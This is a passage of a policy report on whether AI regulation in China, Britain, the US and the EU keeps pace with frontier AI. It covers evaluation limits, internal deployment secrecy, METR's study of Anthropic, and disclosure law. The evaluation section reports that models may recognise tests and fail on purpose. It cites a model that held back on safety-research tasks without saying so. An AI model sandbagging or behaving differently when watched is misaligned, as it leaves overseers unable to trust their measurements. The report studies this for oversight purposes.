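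China has acted quickly on rules for single applications but more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included such a law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but none was enacted in either year.

### Britain waits for others

Britain was early to study frontier AI. It announced a taskforce in April 2023, and by that November had turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the first state body of its kind. The institute tests models before release, but developers give it access voluntarily. Anthropic lists it among the testers that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

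That arrangement could become harder to keep. Conner asks whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a decision made in Washington could end Britain's early access to the most important models, and Britain has no law it could use to demand that access back.

The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but more than 28 months later it has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

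Burnham had set out the plan on 30 November in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI.

This order has some logic. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and they might launch late in Britain, or not at all, if they disliked a British law. Shared principles would reduce that risk. But the G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so the least willing member can delay an agreement. A compact would also be soft law, and Britain would still need a bill to enforce it at home. This potentially slow approach is hard to reconcile with Burnham's warning, in the same speech,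 that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction.

### Which fast rules lasted?

The table uses the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the trigger unless a rule had a more specific one. This is a rough choice, particularly for the state laws, which address dangers that ChatGPT itself did not pose. The table also includes the EU's duties for general-purpose models as a comparison.

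| Rule | In force | From trigger | From first public draft or bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days (from the models' release) | No draft |
| US pre-release framework (voluntary) | 31 July 2026 (date of text) | Under 4 months (from Mythos announcement) | No draft |
| China, generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months | 4 months |
| US executive order of 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 11 months | No draft |
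| EU, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 months | 26 months (from Parliament's text of June 2023) |
| China, labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | 33 months | 11½ months |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 37 months | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 49 months | 22 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 49 months | 5 months from signature |
| Britain, frontier AI bill | None | 48 months so far | No bill |

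The quickest American measures were the least durable. A new president ended Biden's 2023 order with a signature, and the export controls lasted 18 days. A later president could drop the framework just as easily. But rules made quickly can last, as China's generative AI measures did. They outlasted Biden's order despite having "interim" in their title, and no election brought in a government that wanted to repeal them. SB 53 is harder to undo than an executive order because the legislature would have to vote to repeal it, though Congress could override it. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

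How well companies could predict government action depended more on whether the rules were published than on how fast the government moved. Chinese companies had four months to read the draft measures, though these were vague, and Californian companies had three months between the signing of the state's law and the date it took effect. Anthropic had no notice. In June Axios' *AI+ Government* called the American approach a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in individual companies without clear rules. A developer planning to release a model in early 2027 still can't look up the level of hacking ability at which the US government would expect to see the model before release.

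The American measures of 2026 were aimed most directly at the frontier, but they addressed only one of its risks, since the classified threshold concerns hacking. The order does not cover help with biological weapons, for example, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The best open models are Chinese, and their developers would have been very unlikely to volunteer for NSA testing even if the framework had included them. China's measures mainly regulate what chatbots tell the public, and they exempt models that a company does not release to the public. Of the American rules in the table, SB 53 covers the widest range of catastrophic risks. It is public and fairly durable, but it has the weakest powers.

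None of the American measures creates a power to stop a dangerous release under published criteria, with a right of appeal. Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to create one. The EU has something close to it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaches the AI Act, and the developer can challenge the order in court. The Commission gained this power more than five years after it proposed the Act.

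## Can overseers measure AI fast enough?

Officials can't apply many AI rules without an evaluation, a set of tasks or questions that shows what a model can do. The American framework of July 2026 applies to models whose hacking ability exceeds a classified level, and the EU can impose its strictest duties on a model because of its capabilities, even if its training fell below the computation threshold.

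An evaluation can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, the testers can conclude that it lacks the ability, provided they gave it good tools and enough attempts. Developers often rely on such failures to argue that a model is safe to release, so they need tests that include tasks the model can't do. Once a model solves nearly every task, the test shows only that the model is at least that capable.

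Anthropic had this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The model did so well on the company's tests of automated AI research that the tests could no longer rule out a level of ability that would have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. They may well have been right, but a regulator would be relying on employees' opinion of their own company's product.

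### A test suite that lasted fourteen weeks

Benchmarks used to last for years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, which is about as high as a model can legitimately score, because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

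METR released an enlarged set of tasks for measuring time horizons on 29 January 2026. METR (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February. By 8 May, 14 weeks after its release, the suite could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos that day, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

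A saturated time horizon behaves differently from a saturated exam. The score doesn't level off, but the uncertainty grows, because hardly any failures remain to show where the model's limit lies. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that a single task added or removed might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. (METR now puts it at around 12, having corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.)

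Running the tests is fairly quick. METR says the thousand or so runs in an evaluation should take about a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to get access to the model and find the software that brings out its best performance. Then equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review any run in which the agent may have cheated. Two weeks is only about an eighth of the latest doubling time, so a regulator could tolerate that delay.

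Limited testing capacity is a bigger problem. In May, METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Older models are also hard to retest. When METR introduced the January suite, it recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026).

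### What it costs to time people

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but somebody has to find out how long they take people. Suppose that METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and had two people attempt every one:

$$50 \times 2 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

That is 80 weeks of full-time work for one person. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so the work would cost at least $160,000. With specialists who charge $300 an hour, it would cost $960,000. Both figures leave out the cost of designing the tasks and paying for failed attempts.

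Measuring more capable models costs more because it requires longer tasks, and tasks that are twice as long take twice as many hours to time. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the cost of keeping 50 tasks at the frontier would grow about tenfold each year, from $160,000 to $1.6 million after one year and $16 million after two.

More money also can't eliminate all of the delay. METR could hire 100 people to work on 100 attempts at once, but a 1,000-hour task would still take each of them 25 weeks, during which the time horizon would double one and a half times. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to tasks lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs.

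METR can avoid much of this by using estimates, as it did for most of the longest tasks in the January suite, but that makes the measurement less certain for the newest models. Long projects also tend to be messy, and experts may disagree about whether the result is any good, a problem that more money can't solve. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about.

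### When the model recognises the test

So far, this section has assumed that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption is less reliable when a model can distinguish between the two. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or unusually easy opportunities to misbehave, and models' written reasoning sometimes includes statements that they are probably being evaluated.

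A model's ability to recognise a test matters most for tests of behaviour. If a model refuses to blackmail an executive in a scenario it recognises as artificial, testers learn little about what it would do with a real one. Capability tests are more robust, because a model can't fake an exploit that works. But it could fail on purpose if it had reason to hide an ability, and testers could then take little reassurance from its failures.

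A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. The model scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These scores are hard to interpret because the new model may be as well behaved as the old one, or it may behave slightly worse and recognise more of the tests.

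Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations. They can also find the signals inside a model that are associated with recognising a test, suppress them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Both methods help, but they add work to every evaluation, and a scenario that fools one model may not fool the next.

### Eleven million dollars

Most of the testing described so far is done by developers and a non-profit. The American government has its own centre for the purpose inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Press reports usually give its budget as $10 million a year, but official documents and outside analysts use several figures:

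| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's allocation for fiscal year 2026 |
| $11.0 million | NIST's own figure for the centre, before any increase |
| About $15 million | IFP's figure, which adds half of a two-year loan |
| $28.0 million | The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 |

The first figure comes from the congressional agreement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes. It is a maximum, while the agreement sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the official figures of $11.0 million and $28.0 million. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to have more money, counts a $10 million government loan spread over two years. "About $10 million" is therefore roughly right for the regular budget, though slightly low.

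The centre's staff numbers are harder to determine. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work and requests 34 more. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $11 million would pay for 31 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, close to what the administration requested, and that a version able to do everything in the government's AI plan would need $84 million. Running evaluations and monitoring the field would alone cost $13.7 million, more than the centre's whole regular budget. Even $84 million may be too little, because IFP assumes that evaluations, once built, can run "for many years before needing major updates". That may hold for some tests, such as checks for political propaganda in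 Chinese models, but METR's suite needed longer tasks within weeks.

The administration seems to want the centre to grow. Its request for AI funding, prepared before the Mythos announcement, was the only programme increase in a NIST budget that otherwise consisted of cuts. In June a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, the centre's existence depends on the administration of the day.

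The US centre for AI safety has meanwhile been losing people. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its allocation was still $10 million. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August. More money would not fix that, because outsiders can't use results the centre doesn't publish.

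According to the same article, the centre's allocation is about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The gap is far larger as a share of total government spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain on that measure.

The EU's counterpart is the AI Office, which the European Commission planned in 2024 to staff with more than 140 people. That is a large team for the field, but only one of the Office's five original units dealt with AI safety. The others covered areas such as regulation, robotics research and support for European AI companies. The Office also has to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act, a job that neither the American nor the British body has.

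These are tiny organisations next to a mature regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration has a budget of roughly $7 billion a year, nearly half of it from industry fees. That is more than 600 times the American AI centre's budget, though the FDA also oversees much of the country's food, as well as medicines, medical devices and tobacco. A more useful difference is that a drug company must pay for its own clinical trials and convince the agency that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. If a trial is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. When a test of an AI model is inconclusive, the developer can usually release the model anyway, so weak measurements favour the developer.

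### Advice that goes out of date

Legislators rarely read evaluations themselves. They rely on others to summarize the research, and these summaries also go out of date quickly. The text of the first *International AI Safety Report* was finished on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a reasoning model that did far better than earlier models on several hard benchmarks. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had to add a note about the results before the report came out in January 2025.

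The next full edition was not due for a year, so Bengio and colleagues published two shorter "key updates" in between. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed in February 2026. The updates cut the longest wait between publications from about a year to less than nine months, and the October update could focus on what had changed.

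The UN has moved reasonably fast for a body with 193 member states. The General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva that month. According to Stanciuc, the panel argued that both regulation and the basic research needed to write good rules were lagging.

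A panel can summarise studies every few months instead of every year, but more frequent summaries won't provide evidence about a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for. Interim updates help most where evidence exists but policymakers haven't heard about it.

### Can better methods restore measurement?

The outlook is less bleak for rules that depend on a fixed level of ability. A breath test for drivers does not need to measure precisely how drunk someone is far above the legal limit. Likewise, if the US government has a reliable test for its hacking threshold, it doesn't matter how easily the newest models pass, because the rule applies to them anyway. Saturation is a serious problem when the threshold lies above the hardest available task. This is the case when testing whether a model can replace a research team, and for any claim that a model is still safely below some dangerous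 level.

Harder tests can also be built. METR had a suite with longer tasks by November, 196 days after the notice that the old one had become unreliable at the top of its range. At the latest doubling time, the horizon would have doubled almost twice in that time. Kinniment and colleagues, who carried out the update, still warned in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who extends such a test also publish plots showing whether the longer tasks are harder for AI.

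Another approach avoids timing people on enormous tasks. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone eight hours to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of test doesn't saturate easily, because a program can usually be made faster still, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was better at the job. But it covers one task and only compares two models, so a regulator can't use it to judge whether either is dangerous. METR published the paper on 30 November, three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

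Deeper access gives evaluators evidence that no outside test can provide. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic staff's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. METR made its observations on 23 September, 47 days before they were published, and Anthropic could review and edit the text.

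METR then saw much more internal information for a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic withheld most of the strongest evidence from the published version. Even for people who could read all of it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about how to combine it. Besides access, evaluators therefore need to know how the internal data would differ if AI were speeding up research a lot rather than a little.

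AI can do some of the measuring. METR already uses language models to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, before people review them. ErnestScribbler had AI write practically all of the code for a reanalysis of METR's trend, which suggests that one analyst can now do checks that might once have needed a team. If models keep improving at such tasks, measurement could speed up along with AI development.

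Evaluation also needs judgment, where AI is weaker, as METR found when it asked models to design new tests. Relying on AI for this also brings back the problem of trust, because even if a model is good enough to design a test for its successor, somebody first has to establish that it did so honestly. OpenAI found in November that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when similar work was presented as capabilities research, and that it did not disclose that it was holding back. A regulator with a few dozen staff would have trouble detecting this kind of underperformance.

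## Does secrecy make the gap wider?

AI companies usually use a new model internally before anyone outside can use it. This internal deployment may last for weeks or months, and some models never go on sale. If only the developers can use the strongest models, public benchmark scores, academic studies and news stories describe an older generation of AI. Officials who rely on these sources will notice new abilities late, which delays drafting, applying and enforcing rules.

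A company that uses its best unreleased model to speed up its own research also affects what it can release next and how soon. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) therefore calls internal use "upstream" of public release. A regulator who watches only public releases would not learn of the speed-up until the improved models came out.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on this comes from METR, which from 12 August to 29 October 2026 studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they saw scores for unreleased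 models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

METR published its assessment on 5 November, a week after the visit ended. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

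The figure for models from all developers was lower, at 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains and make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR's staff guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. They did not all agree on the overall speed-up, and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

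Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the details were confidential and might help rival developers speed up. METR replied, in effect, that the public now had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

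There is reason to give that judgment some weight, since METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, took no payment, and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. But METR can do such studies only if companies let it in, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

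An earlier exercise went better. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Except where METR noted otherwise in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Information about that danger is presumably less useful to a competitor than knowing how to train models faster. If so, companies will be most secretive about the pace of their research, which governments need to know when they decide how long they can take to make a rule.

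### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models on 14 August, and METR also read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

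The public sentence was accurate if the central estimate was right, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was almost exactly two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

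In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic more about speed than about danger. It agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

METR's review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it described. At METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, AI agents' time horizon would have doubled about once in that period. The delay adds little to the 39 months the EU took to make its AI Act, but it is very long for a government that wants to respond within weeks, as the US government did in June.

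Secrecy may not have hidden the main news, though. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised by METR's findings. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.) Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in a system card about six weeks earlier, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors.

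Mowshowitz explains that the scores of released models alone could be read as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the underlying rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 to 1.9, well within the margin of error, but it made a single jump much less plausible.

Specialists also failed to predict the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An official with less time and no private data would probably have done no better.

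Access exposed a weak argument as well as a hidden number. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the case relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

Full disclosure wouldn't settle the matter, however. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. The figure of 12, published alone, would have misled people far more than "not yet by a factor of 2" did.

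### How long models stay inside

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. When the EU's member governments agreed on their joint position on the AI Act in December 2022, OpenAI already had a model considerably stronger than the newly released ChatGPT, but the public could not use it.

More recent intervals between internal access and release seem shorter, though companies seldom publish the dates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release in a chart of how much code the company's staff write. METR completed its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the release, so the company had that model for at least that long before releasing it.

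Some of this time goes into making a model safer. OpenAI spent much of the seven months before GPT-4's release on testing and safeguards, and a rule that simply punished long intervals would encourage companies to rush. Outside testers also need time before release. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Mythos 5.1 and still relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

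Other models are never released. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Nobody outside the company can study such a model without an invitation, and a law that covers only released models will never apply to it.

Models may also have weaker safeguards inside a company than outside. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 primer on internal deployment, raised this possibility but called it speculative because outsiders could see so little. The Next Web's article describes a real case. Anthropic had introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on its contractors' chats. The public learned of this lapse in August 2026, fifteen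 months after it began.

### A falling transparency score

The public knows fairly little even about the models it can use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company discloses the computation used in its final training run, its data sources, and which outsiders tested the model before release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six that did not, and let companies respond to the results.

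The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

Part of the fall comes from changes in how the average was measured. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

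But companies did withdraw some information. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it remained one of the most open companies. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when researchers contacted them also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models helps run. Transparency therefore likely declined, though probably by less than 17 points.

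Training computation was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The AI Act uses it to identify models that pose systemic risk, so outsiders often can't check whether a model has crossed the threshold. The index came out in December 2025, before the American state laws on frontier AI took effect, so the next edition may show whether those laws have increased disclosure.

### What the law makes developers reveal

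California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same. Both laws also make developers report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits.

SB 53 partly covers internal deployment. A developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count as a critical incident even if the developer has never released the model.

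The fuller report on each model covers its intended uses and summarizes the risk assessments. Developers must produce it only when they make the model available to others, so Model 2 would not require one. The quarterly summaries concern catastrophic risk, which a company that has doubled the speed of its research may honestly rate as low, as Anthropic did in August. California's officials could therefore learn little about the pace of research even if they received every summary on time.

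The EU's rules depend even more on release. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. However, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computation threshold, which may be well before launch. Developers that follow the code of practice also send the AI Office a detailed safety report by the time of release, but need to publish only a summary.

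The Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model that only helps its researchers fits that description. The Commission could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product. Until someone tests the question, developers have an incentive to prefer the first reading.

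*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes this blurred line between exempt research and regulated deployment as a general weakness of current rules. Another weakness is that legislators wrote the rules for products with a launch date, but developers modify their internal systems continuously. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to fill the gap by listing what companies should disclose about a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and about who is responsible for it. Some of this would be public, and some would go in the private reports that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code require.

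### What an employee may say

Employees can sometimes reveal what a company does not disclose. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming, and it does not cover anyone who goes to a newspaper.

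The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law. The EU's protection is broader. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. But it protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

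None of these rules would clearly have protected an Anthropic employee who revealed in August that the company's estimate was almost exactly two. Fast research is not illegal, and an employee who agreed with METR that the risk was low could not have reported a catastrophic danger in good faith. Whistleblower laws are better suited to exposing misconduct than to keeping governments informed of how quickly a technology is advancing.

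### The case for keeping secrets

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions, saying the missing details had commercial value and rivals could use them to speed up their own research. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

This argument is self-interested, but it may also be right. If Anthropic is speeding up faster than the rest of the industry, publishing its methods might help other companies catch up. Several companies would then be advancing the frontier instead of one, and governments would have even less time to respond. On this view, some secrecy narrows the gap between AI and its governance.

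Disclosure can also help people who want to misuse a model. A company that announced a flaw in its bioweapon filters before fixing it would be alerting those people to it. Anthropic might not have given METR access without the right to redact. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

Anthropic alone decided what to remove, at a time when it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to care how investors, rivals and regulators would react. Nobody has shown that it abused this power, and METR's most uncomfortable conclusions did appear. But an outsider can't tell whether a redaction protects a training method or the company's reputation unless an evaluator is willing to complain.

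### Secrets from the public, secrets from the state

The risk of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish something, but a weaker reason to withhold it from officials who can read it in confidence. This difference is central to a dispute in Britain. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing the risk of accelerating other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that withholding the report made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

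Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a case against publication did not rule out private disclosure to a committee. Anthropic could reasonably respond that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that a committee of politicians is not a regulator with secure systems. But White's letter makes a different argument, and officials could address these concerns with tighter conditions, such as a reading room and a ban on copying.

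Britain has no law on frontier AI that would let a regulator demand the report. The US Congress can issue subpoenas, and Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

Routine reporting might work better than one-off demands. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects human oversight. These include how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert instructions, and how a company distributes its computing power, which is close to the subject of the check that Anthropic dropped. For the more sensitive measures, the paper suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. There are so few frontier developers that each could subtract its own figure from a total and make a fair guess about the others.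 But a government could still learn from the totals whether research was speeding up, without learning how.

The American government has gained early access to some models but has refused to release any of its records on the testing framework. It has a decent reason to classify the tests of hacking ability, because if they were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities officials fear most. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, since publishing who decides, how long they may take and how a company can object would not help anyone break into a network. While the framework stays secret, members of Congress, state regulators and allied governments can't easily tell whether a model has gone through federal testing or what it would have taken to fail.

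## Does slow adoption give the law time to catch up?

Many of the harms that AI laws address, such as unfair hiring, grow with adoption. If employers, hospitals and banks take up AI slowly, regulators may have much more time than the growth in capabilities suggests.

### Why adoption might set the pace

The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

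They distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds. Methods, such as large language models, determine what a model can do. Applications are the products companies build with those methods, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product. Capabilities could therefore double every few months while affecting society only as fast as people adopt the products.

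Something slows progress at every stage. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A product has to work reliably in the situations that come up in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples, according to the British magazine Prospect: AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often fail in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections still show the profession growing for decades.

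Narayanan also lists laws and safety among the things that slow adoption, and this may be the best reason to think the law has time to catch up. A company generally can't sell an AI medical device until it has met the rules for medical devices. If the regulator is slow, the device is delayed and patients may lose a benefit, but the device isn't sold unregulated. On this view, AI can get ahead of the law mainly where people may use it without prior approval.

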